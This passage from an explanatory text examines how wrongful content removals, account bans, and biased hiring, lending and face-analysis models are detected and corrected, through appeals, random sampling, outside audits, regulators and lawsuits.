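| Restored videos as a share of all removals | 0.7% | 1.4% |

The first total comes from TheWrap. Tubefilter (2020) gives 6.1 million, which would barely change the percentages.

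If YouTube's reviewers judged the appeals correctly, at least 1.4 per cent of the spring removals were wrong. The true rate depends on how many of the roughly 11.1 million removals that owners didn't appeal were also wrong. If 5 per cent were, the overall rate was 6.3 per cent, or about 715,000 videos. If half were, as among the appealed removals, YouTube removed about 5.7 million videos by mistake.

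The appeals can't narrow this range because the people who appeal aren't typical of everyone whose videos are removed. Someone who knows that her video broke the rules has less reason to appeal, so wrong removals are probably more common among appealed removals than among the rest. But some people with a good case don't appeal because they don't notice the removal, have abandoned their channel or expect to lose. YouTube also stopped giving strikes for most videos it removed without human review, which was fairer to the videos' owners but gave them less reason to appeal.

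YouTube could have estimated its error rate by rechecking a small random sample of removed videos. If reviewers had rechecked 1,000 and found 100 that broke no rule, YouTube would have known that between about 8 and 12 per cent of its removals were mistaken. It put extra staff on appeals instead, which helped the people who appealed but left the overall error rate unknown.

The classifiers also lost useful training data. Reviewers had been clearing millions of flagged videos a quarter, and each was an example of a video the software had wrongly flagged. Successful appeals supplied 161,000 such examples, all from owners who had complained. If YouTube had treated the unreviewed removals as confirmed violations in training, the classifiers would have learned to repeat their own mistakes, like the photo-tagging model described earlier. YouTube doesn't say in its account that it did this.

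In September 2020 Neal Mohan, YouTube's chief product officer, told the *Financial Times* that the company was bringing back more human reviewers because machines could not match their precision, Tubefilter reported. YouTube had expected more mistakes from the start and said it was redeploying reviewers as they became able to return to work, so the appeals were probably not the main reason.

### Checking removals at random

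Meta now takes the kind of sample that would have answered the question about YouTube. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that people review a sample of the content Meta has acted on and judge whether it broke the rules. Two people may judge the same item, with a third to settle any disagreement. Precision is the share of the sample that did break the rules.

Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave the company's first published precision results, which were above 90 per cent on Facebook and above 87 per cent on Instagram. About one removal in ten was therefore a mistake, far more than the 1.4 per cent that appeals could show to be mistaken on YouTube, though the companies and years differ. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) reported precision of about 91 per cent on Facebook and 92 per cent on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026.

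Meta prefers to stress that it wrongly removed less than 0.1 per cent of everything people posted. That fairly measures the risk to an average post, but most posts are not close to breaking any rule. Meta also counts hundreds of billions of items a quarter, and 0.1 per cent of 200 billion would be 200 million.

An average for a whole platform can hide a serious problem with one rule. Suppose Meta removes 100 million posts as spam, 99 per cent of them correctly, and 5 million for violence, 80 per cent of them correctly. It makes a million mistakes under each rule. Its overall precision is 98.1 per cent, and applying that rate to the violence removals would give only about 95,000 mistakes. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) explains that the company therefore measures precision separately for different kinds of content before adding up the mistakes.

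Measurements like these can also show a sudden fault. In the last quarter of 2025, a bug more than doubled the number of wrongful removals for a very brief period, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). But sampling can't reveal a mistake that the reviewers also make. If Meta trains them to misread a slogan as a threat, they will confirm the software's wrongful removals of posts that use it. Sampling also doesn't replace appeals, because rechecking 1,000 posts doesn't correct wrongful removals outside the sample.

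### The Colombian police cartoon

In September 2020, amid protests over a police killing, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon as a comment. It imitated the national police crest and showed three officers beating a person on the ground. A Meta reviewer later mistakenly added the image to a matching bank for criminal organisations. In January 2022, Meta's software matched the comment to the bank and removed it. The user appealed, but Meta upheld the removal, citing a different rule.

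Meta had also removed other copies of the cartoon. The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) reports that 215 users appealed and that Meta's reviewers sided with 210 of them (98 per cent). Each of those decisions restored one copy but left the cartoon's fingerprint in Meta's matching bank. Meta deleted the fingerprint and restored the remaining copies only after the Board took up the case. The Board considered the total number of removals far out of proportion, but Meta would not let it publish the figure.

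This error was much easier to correct than most in a machine learning system, because Meta only had to delete one entry rather than retrain a model. Two reviewers were supposed to agree before an image entered this kind of bank, and an alarm was supposed to alert Meta's engineers if people won many appeals against a banked image. The alarm went off around the time Meta removed the user's cartoon, but a month later nobody had taken the image out of the bank. The Board could not establish whether the engineers had told the people responsible for judging images about the alarm.

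The Board made three recommendations about the banks.

| What the Board asked for | Meta's answer in November 2022 | Status in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reassess banked images when many people appeal and win | Accepted in part | Complete |
| Limit the time between flagging a banked image and removing it | Accepted in part, with different limits for different banks | In progress |
| Publish how often banks contain mistakes, for each policy | Declined | Closed |

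Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon* describes an "appeals circuit breaker" for reassessing banked images, which some teams already had and Meta expected more to adopt. After a small number of successful appeals, if a large enough share of appeals has succeeded, it pauses enforcement against the matching content so that reviewers can look at it again. If the image is harmless, they can remove it from the bank used for matching. Meta's teams also move harmless images into an "ignore" bank so that the software takes no action on future copies.

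Meta doesn't give the numbers that trigger the breaker, but low ones could work. Suppose it trips when at least three of an image's first four appeals succeed. Suppose also that reviewers wrongly restore 5 per cent of appealed copies of a correctly banked image, and restore 98 per cent of copies of a wrongly banked one, as they did with the cartoon. If reviewers' mistakes are independent, the breaker will catch more than 99 per cent of wrongly banked images that get four appeals, and will pause only about one in 2,000 correctly banked ones. It would almost certainly have caught the cartoon after four appeals instead of 215.

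The breaker still depends on people appealing. If 3 per cent of removals are appealed, as on YouTube in 2020, it will take about 130 removals to produce four appeals. An image that was banked by mistake and posted by only 50 people may never draw enough appeals to trip the breaker.

Meta declined to publish error rates for the banks. It argued that these figures alone could mislead, because the banks are one part of a larger system and a later step may correct an earlier mistake. That is a reasonable objection to using the figures to measure the whole system. In the cartoon's case, though, the later step was the appeal, which corrected the mistake only for people who appealed.

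Some evidence suggests that the repair has lasted. The Oversight Board's *H2 2023 Transparency Report* noted that Meta had been refining how it reassesses banked content after successful appeals. In 2025 the Board recommended a similar alarm for banned symbols, and Meta replied in *Symbols Adopted By Dangerous Organizations* that it would keep using its existing system to flag banks that may be causing wrongful removals. Neither document says how many images were removed from banks or how long that took. Meta had said earlier that, for some established banks, its staff identify content with a high rate of appeal within 48 hours, but at that time no test of whether the same could be done for other banks had been published.

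### What European appeal figures measure

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives users the right to challenge moderation decisions. In its first two years, people appealed 165 million decisions through the platforms' own systems, and the platforms reversed 30 per cent of them, or nearly 50 million, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). These reversals corrected individual cases, and the total doesn't show how many led a platform to change its software.

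The reversal rate also varies widely between platforms. In the second half of 2025, it was 46 per cent at TikTok, 9.6 per cent at YouTube and 93.5 per cent at the online shop SHEIN, according to Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, which calculated the rates from the companies' official reports. Across all the large platforms that disclosed outcomes, it was 39 per cent. Google Search reported 17.8 million complaints but not their outcomes.

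Reversal rates depend on who appeals as well as on how accurately a platform moderates, so they can't be used to rank the platforms' accuracy. Suppose two platforms each wrongly remove 50,000 posts. One hides its appeal form, so only 10,000 people use it, 8,000 of them with good cause. The other puts an appeal button under every notice, and 200,000 people press it, 30,000 of them with good cause. If both judge the appeals correctly, the first platform reverses 80 per cent and the second only 15 per cent, although the second corrects nearly four times as many mistakes. YouTube may be getting many weak appeals, since it reported about 1.5 million suspensions for complaints it considered manifestly unfounded.

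Users can also take a dispute to an independent out-of-court body, whose decisions don't bind the platform. Maynard counted only about one such dispute for every 3,000 internal complaints decided. In the first half of 2025, these bodies overturned the platforms' decisions in 52 per cent of closed cases about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. In the second half, by Maynard's count, 85.5 per cent of decisions across all large platforms went against the platform.

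That increase probably doesn't mean moderation suddenly got worse. Appeals Centre Europe, one of the bodies, based in Dublin, rules for the user by default if the platform doesn't send it the disputed content within 30 days. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) separates these default decisions from the cases the centre examined between April 2025 and March 2026.

| Decision | Number | Share of all decisions |
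|---|---|---|
| Overturned the platform after seeing the content | 1,714 | 17% |
| Upheld the platform after seeing the content | 1,193 | 12% |
| Found for the user by default | 7,378 | 72% |

The platforms lost 88 per cent of all cases, including default decisions, and 59 per cent of those in which the Appeals Centre saw the content. Neither figure is an error rate for moderation in general, because people choose which disputes to send, and campaign groups sent many of them in batches.

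The rates also differed by type of dispute. The centre overturned 52 per cent of nearly 600 decisions to remove posts, but only about 35 per cent of fewer than 150 account suspensions. The figure for suspensions is especially uncertain because the centre had received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about them and platforms rarely supplied the evidence. The centre's chief executive, Thomas Hughes, said platforms often blamed "operational limitations", according to Courthouse News' *Big Tech’s moderation mistakes are piling up in Europe’s appeals system* (2026).

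A user who wins may still get nothing, and platforms don't consistently tell the centre whether they have followed its decisions. Some do follow them, as Meta did in March 2026 when it restored a Czech photographer's artistic nude that complied with Meta's rules. The centre rules only on individual disputes and doesn't recommend changes to policy or software, but it has begun to send the European Commission examples of recurring problems.

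### Accounts banned by mistake

A ban can also make appealing harder, because the user may lose access to the account, its messages and the explanation for the ban. The Appeals Centre began accepting disputes about bans in June 2025 and had received more than 14,000 requests by March 2026. In *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), its first case about a permanent ban, the Oversight Board upheld Meta's decision. It reported receiving more than 750 public comments, largely from users complaining about their own bans. Many said that Meta had falsely accused them of posting child sexual exploitation. Others had been unable to appeal, or suspected that no human had read their appeal.

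These complaints come from people who chose to write in, so they don't show how common wrongful bans are. Users also can't see who or what judged their appeals. Some individual cases are clearer. The Next Web's *Meta’s AI is deleting accounts* (2026), drawing on reporting by the *New York Times*, describes Camille Hanson, who runs an English-teaching business from Portugal with her husband. In March 2026 Meta flagged her accounts, which had nearly a million followers, for fraud and deception. An automated appeal failed a week later, and Meta told her she could not ask for another review.

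Athenia Rodney, who runs JuneteenthNY, lost her Meta accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers took them over. She sent identity documents, complained to a federal regulator and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn, but made no progress until the *Times* intervened. Meta restored another user's account, banned it again within days for a copyright violation and then restored it again. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking for human review of appeals. Complaints continued into the autumn, when a Toronto woman said Meta's chatbots were her only recourse after it closed her accounts (CP24, *Canadian says Meta won't let her talk to a human*, 2026).

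Meta said in March that AI would do more of the work of judging accounts and handling appeals, and it later laid off some of the people who did that work. The company says its new moderation tools make 13 per cent fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10 per cent more violations. A spokesman said that older tools had made all five bans the *Times* asked about.

The improvement is plausible. Instagram's precision rose while Meta was introducing more advanced models, although that measure covers posts and may not reflect the accuracy of bans. But a tool with better average accuracy can still be bad at appeals, because its value there depends on how it handles the cases that the first decision got wrong.

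Suppose a tool wrongly bans 1,000 accounts and all their owners appeal. If human reviewers reject 10 per cent of the appeals, 100 people stay banned. An AI reviewer that makes 13 per cent fewer mistakes would leave 87 banned if its mistakes were unrelated to the original tool's. But if it relied on the same misleading signs as the tool, it could reject nearly all 1,000 appeals while still being more accurate than people on ordinary cases. Meta's 13 per cent figure is consistent with both outcomes.

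The spokesman's point about older tools has a similar limit, because a better tool can reduce future wrongful bans but helps people already banned only if someone reopens their cases. Meta said in December 2025 that it would continue to review banned accounts to check that they still qualified for removal. The Oversight Board wants companies to let users give written reasons when they appeal and to prioritize human review in borderline cases. It offered these as industry principles rather than formal recommendations because the case was a pilot. Under its present rules, the Board can't hear appeals from people who have lost their accounts.

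### Harmful posts left up

When software wrongly leaves a harmful post up, the person who posted it has no reason to appeal, so the platform has to find the post itself or wait for another user to report it. People are less likely to report abuse in a group whose members enjoy it, and reviewers may reject the reports that do arrive. The Appeals Centre examined more than 2,100 decisions to leave posts up and overturned 63 per cent of them, including 70 per cent of those about hate speech. A Slovak group, digiQ, won 84 per cent of the cases where the centre saw the content. Most of the posts were in Slovak, and the platforms' filters had missed them or the platforms had never assessed them.

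Fewer wrongful removals can mean more harmful posts left up. In January 2025 Meta stopped searching proactively for violations of all but its most serious rules. In the first quarter it removed less content, users appealed less, and fewer posts were restored, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025). Fewer restorations don't prove that the remaining decisions were more accurate. Spam removals on Facebook fell by half, from 730 million to 366 million, so wrongful spam removals would have halved even if accuracy had stayed the same. Harmful content increased after the changes, as Engadget reported in *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*.

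The case in which the Oversight Board upheld the account ban shows how badly the reporting process can fail. An Instagram user with more than 70,000 followers had posted two pictures of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. Meta acted on neither until the journalist complained to employees she knew. They had to escalate her complaints twice because the first review removed only a post insulting her, not the two threatening pictures.

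## Audits by insiders, researchers and journalists

A model can treat a group slightly worse than others without anyone in the group noticing. Barcelona Activa, the city's public employment agency, searches for candidates with commercial software called TalentClue, and its staff then draw up a shortlist for each employer. Galdón-Clavell's *Applied and Filtered* (2026) reports that between 2017 and 2022 women made the shortlist for mid-salary jobs 7.4 per cent of the time, and men 9.5 per cent. More than nine in ten candidates of either sex were not shortlisted, so no woman could have told from her own rejection that men were doing better.

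Auditors find such patterns by comparing a model's outputs for different groups, or for inputs that differ in only one respect. Some auditors work for the operator, while others are academics, journalists, campaigners or curious users.

### Pairs, test accounts and company records

The simplest audit changes one detail of an input and keeps the rest the same. In September 2020 Twitter users suspected that the site's software for cropping photo previews was more likely to show white faces than others. One posted tall pictures with Mitch McConnell, a white senator, at one end and Barack Obama at the other. The preview showed McConnell whichever end he was at. Swapping the two men ruled out position as the explanation, but not lighting or expression, so a proper test needs many pairs of faces.

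Auditors test a system that responds to weeks of viewing by creating accounts and giving them viewing histories, since they can't test it with just a pair of inputs. The test of TikTok's "Not Interested" button used this method.

Both methods show how a model handles the auditor's own inputs. To learn how it affected real people, an auditor needs the operator's records, such as the repayment data behind the fintech lending audit. Even with records, an auditor who pools results from different models can miss disparities within each one. For example, a hiring model for one job might recommend 80 per cent of white applicants and 40 per cent of Black applicants, while a model for another job does the reverse. If each group's applicants are split evenly between the two jobs, the combined rate is 60 per cent for both groups, and the models look fair.

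Pymetrics screens job applicants with online games. American regulators use a rule of thumb that compares a group's selection rate with that of the most successful group. A ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign if chance is unlikely to explain it. Across all its jobs, pymetrics recommended 52.5 per cent of Black applicants and 58.3 per cent of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. The company's researchers had earlier published a similar finding. When Bommasani and colleagues checked each job separately, 10.6 per cent of jobs failed the test for Black applicants. Those jobs received 26 per cent of Black applicants' applications.

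Only about 40 per cent of applicants had stated their race, and the analysis excluded jobs with too few who had. The researchers also had no independent measure of who would have done the jobs well. A failed ratio is therefore a reason to investigate a model, not proof that its recommendations were wrong.

### Gender Shades and the companies it named

The best measurement of what happens after an audit dates from 2017 and 2018 and describes products as they were then. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested software from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++ that labels a face as male or female. The right answer was available for everyone in the test, whereas lenders can't see whether the borrowers they refused would have repaid.

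The companies could easily have overlooked the fault, because the usual test photographs showed mostly lighter-skinned people. In one standard set, darker-skinned women made up 4.4 per cent of the faces. A model that got 35 per cent of them wrong and everyone else right would have had an overall error rate of 1.5 per cent. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built a more balanced set from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. About 270 of them were darker-skinned women. The least accurate company's software got 34.7 per cent of these women wrong, while no company's software got more than 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men wrong.

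The researchers sent their paper to the three companies on 19 December 2017 and publicly named them in February 2018. IBM released a new version 66 days after receiving the paper, Microsoft after 189 days and Face++ after 190. Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos (*Actionable Auditing*, 2019).

| Company | Error for darker-skinned women, May 2017 | Same measure, August 2018 |
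|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |

Each figure is based on about 270 faces, so Microsoft's software still misclassified about four, and Amazon's error rate has a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points. Chance can't explain the difference between the two companies' rates. IBM fits the pattern less well, since its repaired software was only somewhat better than Kairos's, which no audit had named.

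The follow-up doesn't prove that the audit caused the improvements. Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may have been improving too, and the three companies named in the audit may already have been preparing new versions. But IBM and Microsoft both referred to the audit when announcing their updates, and in all three products the group with the worst results improved most. Overall error rates also fell, by between 5.7 and 8.3 percentage points.

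A company can also make a repair look better by choosing how to measure it. IBM built its own version of the test and reported an error rate of 3.5 per cent for darker-skinned women, about a fifth of the rate Raji and Buolamwini found. IBM counted only the answers its software gave with at least 99 per cent confidence.

Later tests suggest that the correction didn't spread far beyond the companies and tasks that auditors had named. *Saving Face* (2020) used photographs of celebrities to compare error rates for lighter-skinned men and darker-skinned women. The gap in labelling gender was 0.25 percentage points at Microsoft and 0.5 at Amazon, which the follow-up audit had named. It was 19.1 points at Clarifai, which neither audit had covered. Amazon and Microsoft still had large gaps on other tasks. The earlier tests used different photographs, so Amazon's apparent improvement from 2018 is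 only approximate, but *Saving Face* tested all three companies on the same photographs.

In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 algorithms on a different task, checking whether two photographs show the same person. False matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones, depending on the algorithm. In 2020, after protests over racism and policing, IBM left the facial recognition market, and Amazon and Microsoft said they would stop selling the technology to the police, at least for a time. By then people were arguing about whether the police should use it at all, and a lower error rate would not have settled that question.

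### Four errors and the people who found them

Elsewhere the evidence on repairs is thinner, but four cases show how much depends on who does the looking.

| System | Who raised the problem | Time until a change | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's recruiting tool | Its own developers, by 2015 | Up to two years | Amazon edited the models, then disbanded the team |
| HireVue's facial analysis | A campaign group, in November 2019 | Four months | HireVue removed the feature |
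| Twitter's image cropping | Users, in September 2020 | Eight months | Twitter stopped cropping most photos in its phone apps |
| Health-care algorithm | Academic researchers, in 2019 | No date published | The maker tested a new target |

Amazon's developers had the best access to the system they were examining. Dastin (2018) reports in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* that they began work on the tool in 2014 and built 500 models that looked for about 50,000 terms in CVs. The models learned from ten years of applications, most of them from men. By 2015 the company knew that the models marked down graduates of two women's colleges and CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain".

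Amazon made the models neutral towards those terms, but thousands of others could still stand in for an applicant's sex. For example, the models favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which were more common on male engineers' CVs. The edit removed one effect of the bias but left its source in the training data.

By early 2017 Amazon had disbanded the team working on the recruiting tool. Bias may not have been the main reason, because the models also recommended unqualified people for all sorts of jobs, almost at random. Dastin's report relied on five anonymous sources. Amazon told him that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but didn't dispute that recruiters had looked at its recommendations. Any applicants the tool had marked down could not have known until the report appeared in October 2018, more than three years after Amazon found the fault.

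HireVue sells software for video interviews, and some of its assessments scored candidates partly on their facial expressions. In November 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, complained to the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency. EPIC (2019) accused the company of falsely denying that it used facial recognition and of judging people with a secret algorithm. HireVue stopped using facial analysis in March 2020 and announced this in January 2021, as Maurer (2021) reports in *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening*.

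HireVue said its analysis of language had improved so much that facial analysis no longer added significant value. The timing fits that explanation, but it also fits a decision made under pressure. The outside audit that HireVue published with the announcement can't have led to the removal, because ORCAA (2021), the consultancy that did the audit, dates that work to April and May 2020. The audit covered one use, ready-made assessments for people early in their careers, and HireVue quotes its conclusion that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". Nobody published a test of how well the facial scores had predicted performance, so applicants who had already lost jobs because of their expressions did not learn whether those scores were accurate.

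Twitter had checked its cropping software for bias before releasing it and found none. After the complaints, its researchers ran a much larger set of paired photographs through the model. The results departed from an even split by 8 per cent in favour of women over men and 4 per cent in favour of white people over Black people. This confirmed a bias, though a smaller one than the most striking examples online had suggested. Twitter decided that people should choose how to crop their own pictures, and in May 2021 it began showing most photographs in full in its phone apps.

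All three companies withdrew a feature instead of making it fairer. They lost little by doing so, because recruiters could still read CVs themselves, HireVue had other ways of scoring interviews, and the app could show whole photographs without a cropping model. A hospital system with too few places for everyone who is ill still has to choose patients.

The health-care algorithm described earlier chose patients by their predicted costs instead of their needs. Obermeyer and colleagues could see the fault because a hospital's records let them compare the scores with patients' illnesses as well as their costs. Among patients who scored high enough for automatic referral to extra care, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Less money had been spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same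 score. Removing the disparity would have raised the Black share of those referred from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

The researchers took their findings to the maker, which confirmed them on its own data for 3.7 million patients. Together they built a version that predicted a combination of health and cost. In a test on past records, the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients with the same scores was 84 per cent smaller under this version. This was a model-level correction, but the researchers didn't measure how many hospitals later used a corrected version.

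### Checking Meta's repair with twenty-dollar ads

Outsiders can also test whether a company's repair works. Meta's software selects which users see an ad, and it can favour one race or sex even if the advertiser didn't ask for that. After a legal settlement in 2022, Meta began adjusting the delivery of housing ads so that the people who saw them more closely matched, in race and sex, the people eligible to see them. It later voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads.

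Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, ran 36 pairs of identical ads, each for a day with a budget of $20. They told Meta that one ad in each pair was for housing, which switched on the adjustment. The ads were actually for things such as golf, hair products and college courses, because running a housing ad without declaring it would have broken Meta's rules. They targeted audiences balanced by race and sex.

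The researchers measured the share of views that would have to move from one group to another to match the target. If the target is an even split and 60 per cent of views go to women, that share is 10 per cent. For race, the share was above 10 per cent in all 18 undeclared ads and below 10 per cent in all 18 declared ones. Meta doesn't publish its targets, so the researchers estimated them from the average audience of the declared ads, which makes those ads look closer to the target than they may have been. The raw figures still show a clear change. An undeclared hair-product ad got 60 to 65 per cent of its views from Black users, and the same ad declared as housing got 43 to 44 per cent.

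When the researchers declared that ad to be for a job or for credit, the figure was 55 to 60 per cent. Meta had therefore corrected the skew much more fully where the settlement required it than where it acted voluntarily, although this comparison is based on one ad shown to three audiences.

The correction also reduced the number of people declared ads reached by 9.8 per cent on average and raised the price of reaching each thousand by 12 per cent. In four of six tests with the hair-product ad, both groups the researchers compared saw it less, so Meta had narrowed the gap partly by showing the ad to fewer people. Imana and colleagues tried dividing an ad's budget between groups instead, which reached more people in every group for less money. Meta's compliance reports would not have revealed any of this, because they count views, so an ad shown 100 times to one woman counts the same as an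 ad shown once to each of 100 women.

### Limits of access and timing

Imana and colleagues could test Meta because anyone can buy an ad, but outsiders have less access to hiring software. Under the agreement for the pymetrics study, the company could not edit or veto the results, but the researchers had to keep company information confidential. Their access ended in December 2025. The researchers worry that their findings may make other companies less willing to share records.

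In Barcelona, TalentClue did not tell even the agency using its software how the software matched and ranked candidates. The agency also kept no record of the search terms its staff chose, or of whether they used the filters for sex and age. Galdón-Clavell could therefore measure the gap between men and women but not say whether the software, the staff or the mix of candidates caused it, so the agency would not know what to repair.

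An audit also describes a system at only one point in time. The overall gap in Barcelona's shortlisting rates was about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 and 1.3 in 2022, so auditors who visited in different years would have reached opposite conclusions. The records show no retraining or deliberate repair between those years. Shortlisting rates roughly halved, from about 18 to 9 per cent, as competition for jobs probably increased. If the rates for men and women had both halved, the gap would have shrunk only to about 3.3 points, so something else must also have narrowed it. Since nobody knows what that was, the gap could widen again. Galdón-Clavell recommends continuous monitoring alongside audits, which would detect such a change, though she works for Eticas, an auditing company.

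The study of pymetrics came out in 2026 but covers applications only up to December 2022, and another company had bought pymetrics in August 2022. Bommasani and colleagues don't report whether the models changed afterwards.

An audit does not by itself oblige the operator to act, and New York City's audit law requires employers to publish results for hiring software but not to fix the software. The companies audited in Gender Shades had commercial reasons to respond, because their customers were paying for accuracy, could compare rival products in the results, and could switch. A hiring-software company's customers are employers, who rarely find out about the good applicants they missed. The applicants have no contract with the company and can't switch to a competitor.

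## Notices, regulators and lawsuits in credit and hiring

People can't switch away from a model that a lender or employer has chosen, but the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) requires an American lender that refuses an application to give the specific main reasons, usually within 30 days. If the lender relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act entitles the applicant to a free copy and lets her dispute any errors in it. The credit bureau then normally has 30 days to investigate, and must correct or delete whatever it can't verify.

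Most rejected job applicants get no comparable notice. No general federal rule makes employers explain a rejection or say whether software ranked the application, though an employer that rejects someone because of an outside company's background report has to show them the report.

### Why correcting a file leaves the model alone

Suppose a lender starts every applicant at 700 points, subtracts 60 for a missed payment and 50 for a credit history of less than two years, and approves anyone with at least 660. A woman with a long history scores 640 because the credit bureau has put a stranger's missed payment on her file. She sees the missed payment in the refusal notice and disputes it. Her score rises to 700 and she gets the loan.

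Suppose a lender takes 50 points off a man's score because he has a short credit history, which leaves him at 650 even though he has never missed a payment. His notice correctly gives the short history as the reason. But people like him repay as often as applicants who score 690, so the lender should take off only 10 points. His file contains no mistake, so he has nothing to dispute. A dispute can change the facts about an applicant (*x*), but not the function that turns those facts into a score (*f*).

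Even the woman's correction may fix only her own file. If the bureau confused her with someone who has the same name and a similar address, it can keep making the same mistake with other people until it changes how it matches records.

A refusal notice therefore records a refusal the lender already knew about, and only sometimes provides evidence of an error. A lender that sends 10,000 notices citing short credit histories still doesn't know how many of those people would have repaid. Notices are most useful for finding errors when the fact they cite is false, or when they name a variable that an outsider would question.

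### The Apple Card complaints

In November 2019, about three months after the Apple Card launched, customers complained on Twitter that Goldman Sachs, the card's issuer, was giving women lower credit limits than men or unfairly turning them down. New York's Department of Financial Services opened an investigation in response to these posts (NYDFS, 2021).

Some of the complaints compared husbands' credit limits with their wives'. These comparisons differ from the paired tests that auditors use, in which only one detail varies, because a couple who share a home and an income can have very different credit histories. For example, one of them may have opened all the accounts while the other only had a card on them. A lender that judges each person's own history will then give them different limits without considering sex.

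The regulator could check this properly because it had the bank's records. It reviewed underwriting data for nearly 400,000 New Yorkers and found no evidence of unlawful disparate treatment or disparate impact, according to Orrick's *NYDFS finds credit card underwriting showed no evidence of wrongdoing* (2021). Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a characteristic such as sex or race. Disparate impact means applying a neutral-looking policy that falls more heavily on one group without an adequate business reason.

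The regulator did criticize the bank's customer service and what customers saw as a lack of transparency, Banking Dive reports. Goldman and Apple changed a policy that had made approved customers wait six months before appealing their credit terms, and did more to help rejected applicants improve their credit.

The inquiry changed how customers could challenge a decision and left the scoring alone, which is the right result if the scoring was sound. The inquiry doesn't quite establish that it was, because a lender can obey the law while using an inaccurate model. Checking the model's accuracy requires repayment records, like those in the lending audit by Coots and colleagues.

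### Earnest and the colleges' default rates

A Massachusetts case did address the model itself. In July 2025 the student loan company Earnest agreed to pay the state $2.5 million and change how it lends, according to *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, 2025). Earnest denies the allegations and no court ruled on them, so the account below is the state's.

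Earnest launched its student loan refinancing product in 2015. The *Assurance of Discontinuance*, its settlement with the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, describes the first model as a scorecard with variables and weights that people had chosen because they expected them to predict default. One variable was the cohort default rate, the US Department of Education's measure of how often a college's borrowers default. A borrower with a good job and a clean record could lose points because other people from her college had failed to repay. The state alleges that the variable was more likely to penalise Black and Hispanic applicants than white ones, in both approvals and loan terms.

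Earnest stopped using the variable on 13 September 2017, about two years after the launch and nearly eight years before the settlement, but the variable's effects may have lasted longer. In 2019 Earnest began making new student loans as well as refinancing old ones. The state alleges that Earnest designed the model for the new loans, at least in part, to replicate its refinancing decisions. If some of those decisions dated from before September 2017, the new model could have learned to mark down the same kinds of applicant through other variables, such as the rank of their college. That would have entrenched the error, but the settlement doesn't specify which decisions Earnest used.

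Applicants would have had trouble learning any of this from their refusal notices. Earnest employees who refused applicants manually picked up to three reasons from a drop-down menu, and some versions of the menu left out educational variables that the models used. If the real reason wasn't listed, they picked another. Earnest also tried generating the reasons with a model. When it sometimes failed to produce a specific reason, an employee had to work out why the lending model had refused the applicant without being able to see how it had reached its decision. An applicant who lost points because of her college might have been told that her income was too low, and tried to fix the wrong problem.

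The settlement bars Earnest from using a college's cohort default rate or rank in any current or future model, so Earnest can't bring these variables back when it retrains. It also bars the rule Earnest applied until June 2023, which automatically refused anyone without at least a green card.

Earnest must also test its models every year for unfair effects on particular groups, and test again after events such as the launch of a new model or a credible complaint from an employee. It must use interpretable models and check that each refusal notice gives the true reasons. After a first review, it must report to the Attorney General every year for three years.

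Earnest now has to keep records of the data on each application, the model's prediction, the decision and the repayment history of any loan. An investigator could use these records to reconstruct a decision years later. But the repayment histories cover only people who got loans, and the settlement doesn't require Earnest to lend to a sample of the people its models would refuse.

### Disparate impact in lending since July 2026

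Disparate impact, the legal theory behind the claim about Earnest's variable, is well suited to challenging errors in models. A challenger starts by showing that a policy falls more heavily on one group. Approval rates can show this, and a lender has them for everyone who applied, so the challenger doesn't need the missing repayment records of rejected applicants. The lender can answer that the policy serves a legitimate purpose, for instance that a variable helps predict default. The challenger can then argue that a different model would predict just as well and do less harm.

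A disparate impact claim doesn't require proof that anyone intended to discriminate. Disparate treatment is much harder to prove against a model that never receives an applicant's race or sex, unless the lender deliberately chose a variable to stand in for them.

Federal regulators no longer enforce disparate-impact claims in lending. For decades Regulation B, which implements ECOA, recognised these claims. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) published a final rule, effective 21 July, stating that ECOA does not authorise them. The bureau had already dropped disparate impact from its supervision and enforcement to concentrate on direct evidence of intentional discrimination, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing such claims in August, according to Berry's *FTC, like CFPB and others,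 won't enforce disparate impact* (2026).

In *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the CFPB argues mainly from the wording of the statute. ECOA forbids discrimination on the basis of race, sex and other characteristics. The bureau says it has no language about the effects of a policy, unlike the employment and housing laws under which the Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims. Opponents dispute that reading and also cite the law's history, including a 1976 Senate report stating that courts and agencies could look at the effects of a lender's practices. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether ECOA allows disparate-impact claims.

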